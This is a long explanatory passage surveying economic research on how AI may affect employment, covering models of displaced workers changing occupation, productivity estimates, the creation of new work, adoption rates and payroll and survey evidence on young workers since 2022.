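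A general-purpose model may make a bigger difference through speed, since one release can improve performance in many occupations at once. Automation spread gradually from the mid-1980s, and Fan estimates that movement between occupations absorbed about two thirds of the resulting shifts in demand. In a hypothetical case where AI has effects as large as automation's by 2030, movement absorbs less than a third of the shifts at first and about another third over the following decades. Pay in the most exposed occupations drops sharply, then slowly recovers. This version of Fan's model sorts workers into 15 groups of occupations and uses the rate at which people changed jobs between 1976 and 2019. People might move faster if their pay fell faster than anyone's did in those years, but retraining would still take time.

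### When AI makes jobs easier to enter

AI can also give displaced workers more options by helping them do jobs they weren't qualified for. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) includes this effect in a model of the American labour market. In the model, AI can speed up a task, take it over completely, or simplify it by reducing the skill a person needs to do it.

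A worker who lacks the skill for a task is less productive at it, and the penalty grows with the square of the gap:

productivity compared with a sufficiently skilled worker = exp(−0.044 × gap²).

O\*NET rates skills from 1 to 7. Workers who are one level short of a job's requirement are about 4% less productive, those two levels short 16% and those three levels short 33%. If AI lowers the requirement by one level, the most common change in Althoff and Reichardt's moderate scenario, someone who was three levels short becomes about 25% more productive. Someone who already met the requirement gains nothing from the change.

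Althoff and Reichardt estimated the model from the careers of Americans surveyed since 1979, and had language models rate how AI would change each O\*NET task. In the moderate scenario, average wages end up 28% higher than they would be without AI. The 90–10 ratio, which is the pay of a worker at the 90th percentile divided by the pay of one at the 10th, falls by 24%. It falls by 13% in the slow-progress scenario and by 33% in the rapid-progress scenario.

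Simplification accounts for the fall in inequality, which would otherwise increase slightly. Faster work raises average wages by 22% and automation by 8%, while simplification lowers them by about 3% because people learn less from easier tasks.

There is some evidence that simplification has begun. Since 2022, American employers have asked for less specialised expertise when advertising jobs in the occupations that Althoff and Reichardt expect AI to simplify most. Before then, the trend in those occupations was no different from the trend in others. Employers may have had other reasons for the change, so it only weakly supports the forecast.

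Making an occupation easier to enter helps displaced workers more than the people who already work in it. In the model, the occupations that gain the most workers are often those whose relative pay falls the most, as with the inventory clerks in Autor and Thompson's research. A displaced bookkeeper may benefit when AI makes another occupation easier to enter, but will compete with many other applicants for whom it is also easier.

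### Why the two models disagree

Althoff and Reichardt's results look much more hopeful than Fan's, mostly because the two models make different assumptions and measure different things.

| | Fan | Althoff and Reichardt |
|---|---|---|
| What AI does | Reduces the share of tasks that people do | Also speeds up tasks and lowers the skill they require |
| Changing occupation | Harder when the skills are less alike | Costs the same for every move, though pay depends on how well the worker's skills fit |
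| Learning | Workers don't gain skills on the job | Workers gain skills from demanding tasks |
| What the results measure | Pay relative to other occupations | Pay relative to an economy without AI |

Both could be right because of the last difference. If AI raised average pay by 28% but left bookkeepers' pay 10% lower relative to the average, bookkeepers would still earn about 15% more than they would without AI. But Althoff and Reichardt get 28% by assuming that every worker adopts AI. When they add costs of adoption, which are highest for less skilled workers, the average gain shrinks to 0.3%. Bookkeepers would then earn almost 10% less than they would without AI. The fall in inequality shrinks less, to 15%.

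The assumption about changing occupation is harder to defend. Althoff and Reichardt assume that every move costs a worker the equivalent of 29% of a year's pay, whether a bookkeeper becomes a payroll clerk or a plumber. Distance between occupations still matters in the model, because the new plumber's pay would reflect a lack of plumbing skill. Even so, the model doesn't predict well which occupations people move to. Its predicted moves have a correlation of 0.56 with actual ones across 22 broad groups of occupations, but only 0.20 across narrower groups. It is therefore more useful for estimating the overall distribution of pay than for predicting where a particular group of displaced workers would go.

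Fan leaves out simplification, which could make it easier to move between occupations than it was in the 1980s and 1990s. But this may not help displaced office workers much. Althoff and Reichardt expect AI to simplify writing, time management, judgement and critical thinking the most, and the maintenance, repair and installation of equipment the least. So AI would help a warehouse worker move into an office job more than it would help an accountant become an electrician, and it would often be replacing people in the same jobs it made easier to enter.

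### When displaced workers have to search

Neither of these models has unemployment, because pay always adjusts until everyone has a job. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and has displaced workers search for jobs. The Anthropic Institute published this research, and Anthropic has an interest in what people believe about AI's effects because it sells AI. But the assumptions are all public, and readers can change them and see the results in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*

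The model divides workers into two groups. The cognitive group, about 62% of workers, includes managers, professionals, and sales and office staff. AI affects only their tasks. Everyone else, including builders and drivers, is in the other group. When AI takes over cognitive tasks, the following happens each month:

1. Employers need fewer cognitive workers at the current wage.
2. The wage falls towards the level at which all of them would have jobs, but it takes a year to close half the gap.
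3. Employers leave positions empty when people quit, and lay off workers if that isn't enough.
4. Unemployed workers look for jobs in both groups, but their search is much less effective outside their own.

In normal times, searching for a job in the other group is 17% as effective as searching in one's own. Korinek and colleagues based this figure on data from 2010 to 2019, when 19% of unemployed cognitive workers who found a job found it in the other group. The proportion was 28% for sales and office workers and 10% for managers and professionals. By this measure, sales and office workers can move out of cognitive work more easily, though not necessarily into jobs that pay as well.

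The three scenarios run to the start of 2030. Without AI, unemployment would be 3.8% overall and 2.9% among cognitive workers.

| | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI performs or assists with | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of that work in which AI replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
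| Effectiveness of searching in the other group | 17% | 8% | 4% |
| Change in cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Unemployment therefore rises by only a tenth of a percentage point in the modest-change scenario, but nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in the extreme-change scenario. These scenarios are not forecasts, and the researchers give no probabilities for them. McCrory, one of the researchers, told Axios that the scenarios "are not predetermined" (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026).

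The pace of AI adoption explains part of the gap. All three scenarios start in mid-2026, with AI involved in about 1.4% of work. Over the next three and a half years, that share grows by less than one percentage point a year in the modest scenario and by about eight points a year in the extreme one. About 7.5% of cognitive workers leave their jobs in a normal year, so an employer who needs to cut staff by 0.5% over several years can leave a few positions empty as people leave. To cut staff by more than a fifth, mostly in 2028 and 2029, employers have to lay people off, and workers quit less often when other jobs are scarce.

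The breadth of AI's effects matters because it affects where unemployed people can look for work. If AI reduced demand only for bookkeeping, a bookkeeper could search the rest of the cognitive group at no disadvantage. When demand falls across the whole group, its employers stop filling many vacancies, and most new jobs are in the other group, where the bookkeeper's search is far less effective. The extreme scenario therefore resembles the last row of the table for bookkeepers and payroll clerks, except that pay is slow to fall, so many people also lose their jobs.

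Pace and breadth can't explain the whole gap, because the scenarios also differ in how often AI replaces workers, how many new tasks appear and how hard it is to change occupation. Korinek and colleagues chose the lower values for how effective searching is partly because more people would be competing for jobs that other occupations had yet to create. Their choice is reasonable, but they acknowledge that nobody can estimate this effectiveness precisely, since AI has not yet displaced a significant share of workers. One assumption narrows the gap, because the other group advertises half of the extra jobs it needs each month in the extreme scenario, compared with a tenth in the modest one.

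How quickly pay adjusts determines whether cognitive workers lose mainly wages or jobs. In the extreme scenario, their pay is 11.5% lower than it would be without AI. If pay adjusted immediately, their unemployment rate would be 2.6%, but they would earn 42% less. If pay took about seven years to close half the gap, those with jobs would earn 2.8% more than without AI, but 24% would be unemployed. Workers in Fan's model lose mainly pay because pay adjusts fully in it. In a country where employers rarely cut wages, the same clustering would put more people out of work.

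Workers outside the cognitive group gain, as those with little exposure to AI do in Fan's projections. In the extreme scenario, non-cognitive workers' pay is 34% higher than it would be without AI, because the economy grows and few cognitive workers manage to move into their occupations. The model probably makes switching occupation look too attractive, because an accountant who becomes an electrician earns the higher wage from the first day. In earlier research that Korinek and colleagues cite, displaced workers who found new jobs earned 10% to 20% less than before, and the losses were concentrated among those who had changed occupation.

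## Productivity gains, new work and slow adoption

In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, builders and drivers gain partly because AI makes the whole economy more productive. A model that does tasks in hundreds of occupations can take away the jobs displaced workers might have moved to, but it can also lower prices and raise incomes in hundreds of industries, and people can use it to invent things that create work. How much this helps workers depends on whether they can do the new work better than the model and how long firms take to use the model well.

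### Gains across the economy

The productivity effect grows with the share of the economy that a technology affects. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a rule that holds for small changes:

gain in productivity ≈ (share of GDP from affected tasks) × (average cost saving in those tasks).

If bookkeeping makes up 0.5% of GDP and specialised software makes it a third cheaper, the economy becomes about 0.17% more productive. A general-purpose model that cuts costs by only 10% across tasks that make up 20% of GDP makes the economy 2% more productive.

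As with the bookkeeping office's clients, people spend part of these savings on other things, such as building work. The savings from one bookkeeping program would barely raise demand for building, but small savings in most industries could pay for a lot of it. This spending helps displaced workers only if it goes to work that people still do and that those workers can move into. If the model can also do much of what people buy with their extra income, the same productivity gain creates fewer jobs.

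So far, AI's most visible effect on prices has been to raise some of them. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that demand from data centres had pushed up the prices of memory chips and other inputs, and that software prices had risen too, by enough to add to overall inflation. According to the New York Fed (2026), the higher costs are now reaching buyers of consumer electronics.

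### New work since 1940

*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 did kinds of work that had appeared since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% among production workers.

They traced new work through an index that the Census Bureau uses to classify the job titles people write on its forms. When coders keep seeing a title that isn't in the index, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. The 1950 edition added airplane designers, the 1970 edition mental-health counsellors and the 2018 edition cybersecurity analysts. Other additions, such as sommeliers in 2010, came more from rising incomes and changing tastes than from any invention.

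The 60% is approximate, because the Census Bureau doesn't count how many people hold each title. If a tenth of an occupation's titles are new, the researchers assume that a tenth of its workers do new work. In records from 1940, where they could count the people, employment in new titles rose less than this assumption implies, so the true share may be lower. A new title can also describe an old activity that has become more common. For example, the index listed fingernail technicians in 2000, though people had looked after other people's nails long before then.

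To find out which inventions created new work, Autor and colleagues compared patents from 1920 to 2018 with two descriptions of each occupation. They counted a patent as augmenting if it resembled what the occupation produces, because it probably made the product better or more varied. They counted it as automating if it resembled the tasks workers do. For example, a method of strengthening fingernails augments the work of nail technicians, while a mail-processing machine automates the work of mail handlers.

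Occupations with 10% more augmenting patents gained new titles about 2% faster over a decade, while automating patents made no clear difference to new titles. Each 10% increase in augmenting patents also raised an occupation's employment by roughly 0.4% per decade, and the same increase in automating patents lowered it by about as much. Because a growing occupation might attract more inventors, the researchers also used breakthroughs from two decades earlier to predict each occupation's patents, and the results held. These breakthroughs were mostly in engineering, transport and manufacturing at the start of the twentieth century, then increasingly in chemistry, and after 1960 in information technology and electronics.

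The same invention can create work in one occupation and remove it from another. Many recent patents that augment the work of computer systems analysts also automate clerical tasks. A method for storing confidential information, for instance, matches the tasks of billing clerks.

New work has also become less accessible to people who lose old work. Before 1980, much of it was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since then, it has been mainly in well-paid professions and, for people without a college education, in low-paid personal and health services. Technologies that augment workers also seem to have raised employment less since 1980, and those that automate work seem to have reduced it more, though Autor and colleagues consider their patent-based measures too new to be sure.

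### Whether a general-purpose model can do the new work

New tasks support employment only if people do them better or more cheaply than machines. This used to be almost guaranteed, because a welding robot could not become a mental-health counsellor. The forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* argues that it might not hold in future, because people turned to work that relied on brain power when machines replaced muscle power, and it isn't obvious what they would turn to if machines replaced brain power too.

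New tasks usually start small, and small tasks rarely justify the fixed cost of a separate system. In the earlier example of the bookkeeping office, a separate system cost $50,000 a year plus $1 for each hour of work replaced, while staff cost $30 an hour. Automating a new task would therefore save money only once the task took up more than about 1,700 hours a year, and by then it might have spread to other offices and become an occupation. Fitting a shared model to the task cost $5,000 a year plus $3 an hour, so automation would save money above about 185 hours a year, and people might lose the task before it could become an occupation.

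This assumes that a model that can do many existing tasks can also do new ones. Language models learn largely from records of past work, and a new task has few records. Developers also can't easily train a model on the task until someone has worked out what a good result looks like. People could therefore outperform models at each new task for a while, even if models soon catch up. Much of the work created since 1940 also depends on physical presence or a personal relationship. Drama therapy, which was added to the index in 2018, depends on both.

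There is little direct evidence either way. Henseke cites a study of 11 highly exposed occupations in Denmark, in which about 8% of chatbot users said AI had given them entirely new tasks, rising to 17% where employers actively promoted AI. People whose jobs were already changing may be more likely to use AI, so Henseke compared similar occupations across countries with different rates of adoption and found no detectable effect on the creation or loss of tasks. Those data are from 2024, when adoption was low. The census index will be slow to provide evidence because a job title is added only after it becomes common, and Autor and colleagues do not reach a conclusion about AI's effect on new work.

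### Why factories gained little from electricity at first

Even if AI eventually creates plenty of work, the gains may come late. In 1990 the economist Paul David used the history of electricity to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity, an argument Rinehart (2026) retells in testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee. Factories had to change their layout to benefit from electric motors, and large gains came only after 1914–17, more than 30 years after the first power stations opened. Replacing many of the old factories early would have wasted money because they still worked well enough.

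Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call a similar delay the productivity J-curve. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology spend time redesigning their work and training staff. Statistics record the cost of this effort but omit most of the value it creates, so measured productivity falls at first and rises later.

Suppose the bookkeeping office's 250 employees spend a tenth of their 10,000 weekly hours reorganising records and testing software. They complete 900 files a week instead of 1,000, and output per hour falls by 10%. When they finish, each file takes eight hours instead of ten, so they can complete 1,250 files a week, and output per hour is 25% higher than at the start.

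The J-curve also affects when people lose their jobs. The office would need 25 extra people to keep up with its usual 1,000 files while it reorganises, but afterwards it would need only 200 people for the same work. Stable employment during the reorganisation is therefore weak evidence about employment afterwards.

American factories that used AI before language models became common show signs of a J-curve. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* found that adopting AI lowered manufacturers' productivity in the short run, especially in older businesses, while earlier adopters that survived grew faster. Changing a production line is harder than giving office staff a chatbot, so productivity may fall less when firms adopt language models.

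### Point solutions and redesign

Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb distinguish point solutions, which improve one step of a process without changing the rest, from system solutions, which change several connected steps together. For the bookkeeping office, software that checks invoices is a point solution. With a system solution, clients' tills might send each sale to the office immediately, so that the office could warn clients about cash shortages instead of preparing accounts at the end of the month. That would require new contracts and different skills, and the clients would have to change too.

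A point solution can save little because the other steps can't take advantage of it. For instance, a shop that predicts demand more accurately will want to vary its weekly orders, but it can't if its supplier can only deliver a fixed amount. Timothy Bresnahan, one of the economists who introduced the idea of a general-purpose technology, has argued that the most valuable early uses of AI were new systems, such as those that recommend products at large online shops, and had little to do with replacing workers at individual tasks.

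Task-specific AI suits point solutions, but people can use a general-purpose model in the same way. Henseke cites an experiment in which Microsoft's AI assistant reduced the time workers spent on email without changing the number or mix of their tasks. The advantage of a general-purpose model comes when a firm redesigns its work, because one model can take over several connected steps that would otherwise need separate programs, though the firm still has to decide who does what.

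Redesign has larger effects on workers, both good and bad. A point solution might take away part of a few people's work and barely lower prices. A new system can eliminate whole roles, but it is also more likely to produce the large savings and new services that create jobs.

### How quickly AI is spreading

Language models could spread faster than electric motors did because most users already have the computer they need. Henseke notes that generative AI may have spread faster than desktop computers did in the 1980s, and 43% of American workers were using it at work by early 2026. Most firms that adopt AI rent it from a provider and invest little capital, according to an article on the website of RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute.

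Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used it in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% of businesses had used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, and about 10% had by late 2025. The Bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, which immediately raised the figure. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that the share answering yes to the new question rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. If that pace continued, half of American businesses would be using AI by about the end of 2029.

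Large firms are ahead of smaller ones in adopting AI, and Willison (2026) breaks the Census figures down by firm size in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Estimates from other groups of firms are higher. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September 2026, but the data cover customers of Ramp, a payments company, who may not be typical. Benaich (2026) gives the exact share in *AI adoption in 2026*. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia.

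| Who is counted | Share using or paying for AI |
|---|---|
| All US businesses, early October 2026 | 24.6% |
| US businesses with 20 to 49 employees, October 2026 | 23.8% |
| US businesses with 250 or more employees, October 2026 | 40.7% |
| Ramp's business customers, September 2026 | 55.9% |
| Firms in the four-country survey, published in early 2026 | 69% |
| US workers using generative AI on the job, early 2026 | 43% |

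Many firms can adopt AI and still use it little. Executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Even if it doubled their speed during that time, it would save them less than 4% of a 40-hour week. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

AI still requires equipment, but AI companies and their suppliers buy it on behalf of everyone else. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that American investment in data centres will average about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than electrification took. A small firm can therefore start using AI in an afternoon, but if every firm wanted to use it heavily, they would have to wait for more data centres and power supplies.

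### How large the gains could be

Acemoglu expects AI to have a small effect on the economy. Using the formula above, he estimates that it will raise productivity, meaning output from a given amount of labour and capital combined, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives the corresponding increase in GDP as 1.1% to 1.6%.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique, breaks down Acemoglu's estimate of a 0.66% productivity gain. He takes about 20% of tasks to be exposed to AI, based on ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, and assumes that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. A total gain of 0.66% then implies an average saving of about 14% on each automated task.

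The 23% is Svanberg and colleagues' estimate for computer vision when each firm has to build its own system for each task. It therefore assumes task-specific AI and could be far too low for general-purpose AI. Their estimate rises to 88% when one vision system serves the whole economy. With that figure, Acemoglu's formula gives a gain of about 2.5% over ten years. This is almost four times the original estimate but still only a quarter of a percent a year, so cheaper automation of the same tasks can't produce a dramatic change by itself. For larger forecasts to be right, AI would have to do many more tasks, save much more on each, or have effects that the formula leaves out.

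AI can do more than it could when Eloundou and colleagues made their ratings in early 2023, but it is less clear whether it will save as much on the additional tasks. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) explains that Acemoglu separates easy-to-learn tasks, whose results people can check objectively, from hard-to-learn tasks, which require judgement in context. Early experiments mostly measured savings on the easy tasks. Acemoglu's estimate of productivity gains falls to about 0.05% a year when he assumes smaller savings on the hard ones.

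Faster research is probably the most important omission. Baily, Byrne and colleagues argue that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology and an invention that improves the process of inventing. If so, it could keep raising productivity long after firms have automated the tasks they do today. Carollo and colleagues also think large and lasting effects are likely, and point to AI's use in protein research and in speeding up AI research itself. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) concludes that AI could raise productivity quite a lot this decade because it applies to so many tasks, provided firms make the necessary complementary investments.

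The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will transform the economy quickly. They distinguish between invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion happens as law firms adopt it. Most progress in generative AI so far has been invention. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on their work, the answer to how soon AI will transform the economy is "over decades".

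*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply by oliviahelens, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. General-purpose models weaken the comparison in one respect. A factory that wanted a better electric motor had to buy and install one, whereas a law firm that already uses a language model can switch to a better one with little extra work. Even if a firm takes years to adopt its first model, it may take only weeks to adopt later improvements. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for firms that have not yet reorganised, which in 2026 is still most of them.

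Slow adoption would let employers reduce staff as people retired or left, but it would also delay the lower prices and new services that create jobs.

### Productivity up to late 2026

American output per hour grew by 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and by an average of 1.6% a year after that, according to ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025). Employment also grew substantially during the earlier period. If AI restored the 2.3% rate, it would raise productivity far more than Acemoglu expects.

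Productivity growth has picked up recently, but economists disagree about why. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 and that the economy is entering the "harvest phase" of the J-curve. Carollo and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to causes that predate generative AI. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, sees an early effect from AI but calls the signs "debatable and not large". One year of strong growth is not enough to distinguish the harvest phase from ordinary variation.

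Firms themselves are more optimistic. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 American executives, who reported productivity gains. In a later summary, Baslandze and colleagues add that measured gains were smaller than executives perceived and came mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cost cutting. Such gains are better for employment because the firm has more to sell.

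The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. They therefore expect higher output to offset only about half of the labour that AI saves. Employees in the same survey expect employment to rise by 0.5%. These forecasts cover only the respondents' own firms, so they leave out jobs that lower prices might create elsewhere.

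For now, AI supports American employment mainly through spending on the technology. Furman used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. The effect is small because about three quarters of the additional investment is spent on imports. When the estimate includes the rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend, GDP is about 0.6% higher and unemployment about 0.3 percentage points lower. These effects don't depend on AI making anyone more productive. In the same model, if the boom ended and the gains in share prices disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the following year, whether or not the productivity gains had arrived by then.

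## What employment data show since 2022

Most firms have only begun to use AI, and few employers dismiss staff because of a tool their workers use for an hour or two a week. Generative AI has therefore probably had little effect on total employment since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Any effect should be easiest to find in hiring, which employers can cut without dismissing anyone.

### The American labour market in 2026

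In May 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Nothing of that size had happened by the autumn of 2026. In September, Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, saw mounting evidence that the year's recovery in the American labour market had regained some momentum. In October, the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre that has tracked AI and employment for several years, found no clear link between the two, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

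The economists William Rodgers and Alice Kassens calculated that the share of Americans aged 18 to 24 with a job fell by more than two percentage points between April 2023 and December 2025, CIO Dive reports. Most of those affected kept looking for work. Employment among people aged 25 to 64 hardly changed over the same period.

Companies sometimes attribute layoffs to AI, but their announcements are a poor measure of its effect on employment. A firm may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because that sounds better to investors than falling sales. And if a firm stops recruiting juniors because of AI, it reduces employment without any layoffs to report.

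### Young workers on American payrolls

The best-known evidence on young workers comes from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) ranked occupations by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure ratings and tracked monthly employment in each occupation. They found that by September 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen 16% relative to the least exposed. This estimate controls for anything that affected a whole firm. For example, if a bank cut staff of every kind because of high interest rates, the cuts would not count as an effect of exposure.

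*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a revision by the same economists, extends the data to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. It leads with a simpler comparison of employment among 22- to 25-year-olds, which since November 2022 had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other occupations (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025.

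Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment across all ages rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large change in their employment barely affects the total.

The 16% and 19% figures measure different things, so they don't show that the gap grew by three points. The older figure has also become less certain. When the researchers improved how they matched job titles to occupations, the estimates that account for changes at each firm moved more than the simple comparisons. Those estimates still point to a decline among young workers, but their precision depends on which firms the researchers include.

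A bigger concern is that the gap is much smaller in a national survey. In the ADP records, employment of the youngest workers grew 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, the difference was only 2.2 points and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ most for education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed jobs than in other jobs, while the ADP records show it growing more slowly.

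Part of the discrepancy may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. But the ADP sample also contains mostly larger firms, and the main results follow only firms that stayed in the sample throughout. If young office workers found jobs at hospitals or small new businesses, the payroll records would show the drop in office hiring but miss those new jobs.

How people use AI also seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of conversations with Claude to estimate how often people in each occupation hand tasks over to the model and how often they work on tasks with it. When the same calculation includes both kinds of use and overall use, only handing tasks over is clearly associated with lower employment of young workers, about 10% lower for each standard deviation increase in this kind of use. The association weakens steadily with age. Working with the model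 is associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40.

Base pay, by contrast, has changed little with exposure to AI. This may only be because employers are slow to change salaries. The records also leave out bonuses and shares, which make up much of the pay in some of the most exposed occupations.

### Young workers in a household survey

Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), economists at Maryland and Notre Dame, reached a similar conclusion about young workers from different data. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* uses the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 American households that supplies the official unemployment rate. The economists had three language models rate what AI could do in each occupation at four stages: before generative AI, with chatbots, with models that reason step by step, and with agents. They tested whether employment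 changed more between early 2023 and early 2026 in the occupations where these scores had risen most.

The number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for each standard deviation of the increase in exposure. A standard deviation is about 12 points on a 100-point scale, roughly the difference between an average office job and an average computing job. The fall was only 3% to 5% over three-year periods ending in 2025, so it seems to have accelerated. Between 2017 and 2022, before generative AI came into wide use, the same occupations showed no such pattern.

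Total employment fell by an estimated 1.9% per standard deviation, but the margin of error runs from a fall of nearly 5% to a rise of 1%. Workers under 30 make up about a quarter of employment in these occupations, so an 8% fall in their number would by itself reduce the total by about 2%. The survey is too small to detect a change of that size in the total, so the lack of a significant change in total employment is compatible with the loss of young workers.

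The decline in employment was mainly among young people without a degree in office and customer service jobs. Programmers and software developers have received the most attention, and their exposure rose more than almost anyone's, but they accounted for little of the decline. Graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time jobs in the exposed occupations.

Much of this result depends on comparing office work with healthcare and service work. Exposure to AI rose little in hospitals and restaurants, and the number of young workers there stayed about the same. The estimate would look much the same if hospitals had started recruiting more school-leavers for reasons unrelated to AI and some of those recruits would otherwise have worked in offices.

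### Fewer new hires

Several studies attribute the decline to reduced hiring. In the ADP records, young workers in exposed occupations have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs since 2022, by at least as much as other young workers. Layoffs would have raised unemployment among young people who had previously worked in exposed occupations, but Dominski and colleagues found no such rise. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence that layoffs rose among exposed graduates in California.

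Studies differ on who is missing out on the new jobs. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young, because people there take longer to find work. *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) also found a larger fall in job-finding rates in highly exposed occupations. The Dallas Fed, however, found that young employment in these occupations fell mainly because fewer people moved into work from outside the labour force, such as from education, and less because of changes in unemployed people's chances of finding a job.

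Unemployment rates by occupation can miss a fall in entry-level hiring, because surveys usually assign unemployed people to their last occupation. A 22-year-old who never got a first job as a bookkeeper doesn't count as an unemployed bookkeeper, and one who takes a job in a café instead doesn't count as unemployed at all.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, either over time or relative to older graduates. The result held even when they counted people who had stopped looking but still wanted a job. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares graduates by subject. It estimates an initial fall in employment of 5 percentage points for those with the degrees most exposed to AI, and a 13% fall in their earnings, partly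 because more of them started in lower-paying industries. The two findings may be compatible because large losses among graduates in a few subjects can have little effect on the unemployment rate of all graduates, particularly if those affected take worse jobs.

### Firms that adopted AI

Studies based on exposure to AI can't show whether the employers who cut hiring used it. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) could check this in Denmark because they linked survey answers from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accounting, software development and teaching.

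Two years after ChatGPT's release, people who used chatbots earned the same and worked the same hours as similar people who did not. The estimates rule out average effects of more than 2%. Users were somewhat more likely to have changed occupation. Those who did had earnings growth 12 percentage points higher than other workers, but they were too few to affect the average.

Early-career employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at those that didn't. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that AI caused the decline. However, the records end in December 2024, before agents were in common use. Also, about 40% of workers whose employers didn't promote chatbots had used them at work anyway, so the comparison is between workplaces with more and less chatbot use.

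A much larger study, *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026), covers later adoption in more countries. It uses 1.25 billion job advertisements and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. Chandar and Klein Teeselink inferred that a company had adopted AI when it advertised jobs that involved using generative AI, then looked at what happened in its foreign affiliates. A parent company's decision to adopt AI is less likely than an affiliate's own decision to depend on conditions in the affiliate's local labour market, such as a shortage of staff.

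The junior share of the workforce fell in these affiliates mainly because they hired more senior staff. If an affiliate with 40 juniors and 60 seniors hires 20 more seniors, its junior share falls from 40% to 33%, even though it still employs 40 juniors. A falling junior share therefore doesn't necessarily mean that junior employment is falling, although people often treat the two as equivalent.

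Chandar and Klein Teeselink's model separates the productivity effect, which applies to all of a firm's staff, from changes in which tasks each group of workers does. Suppose higher productivity alone would have led an affiliate to employ 5% more people of every kind. If it had 40 juniors and still has 40, AI must have taken over enough of their tasks to offset the two jobs that higher productivity would have added. They found signs of modest productivity gains and modest growth in total employment, though perhaps partly at the expense of rivals.

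Employers can also keep a job and change what it involves. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used a language model to estimate how many of the tasks in each of 9.4 million American job advertisements AI could speed up. Average exposure fell during 2023, which can happen in two ways:

change in average exposure = effect of advertising different jobs + effect of changing the tasks in each job + interaction of the two.

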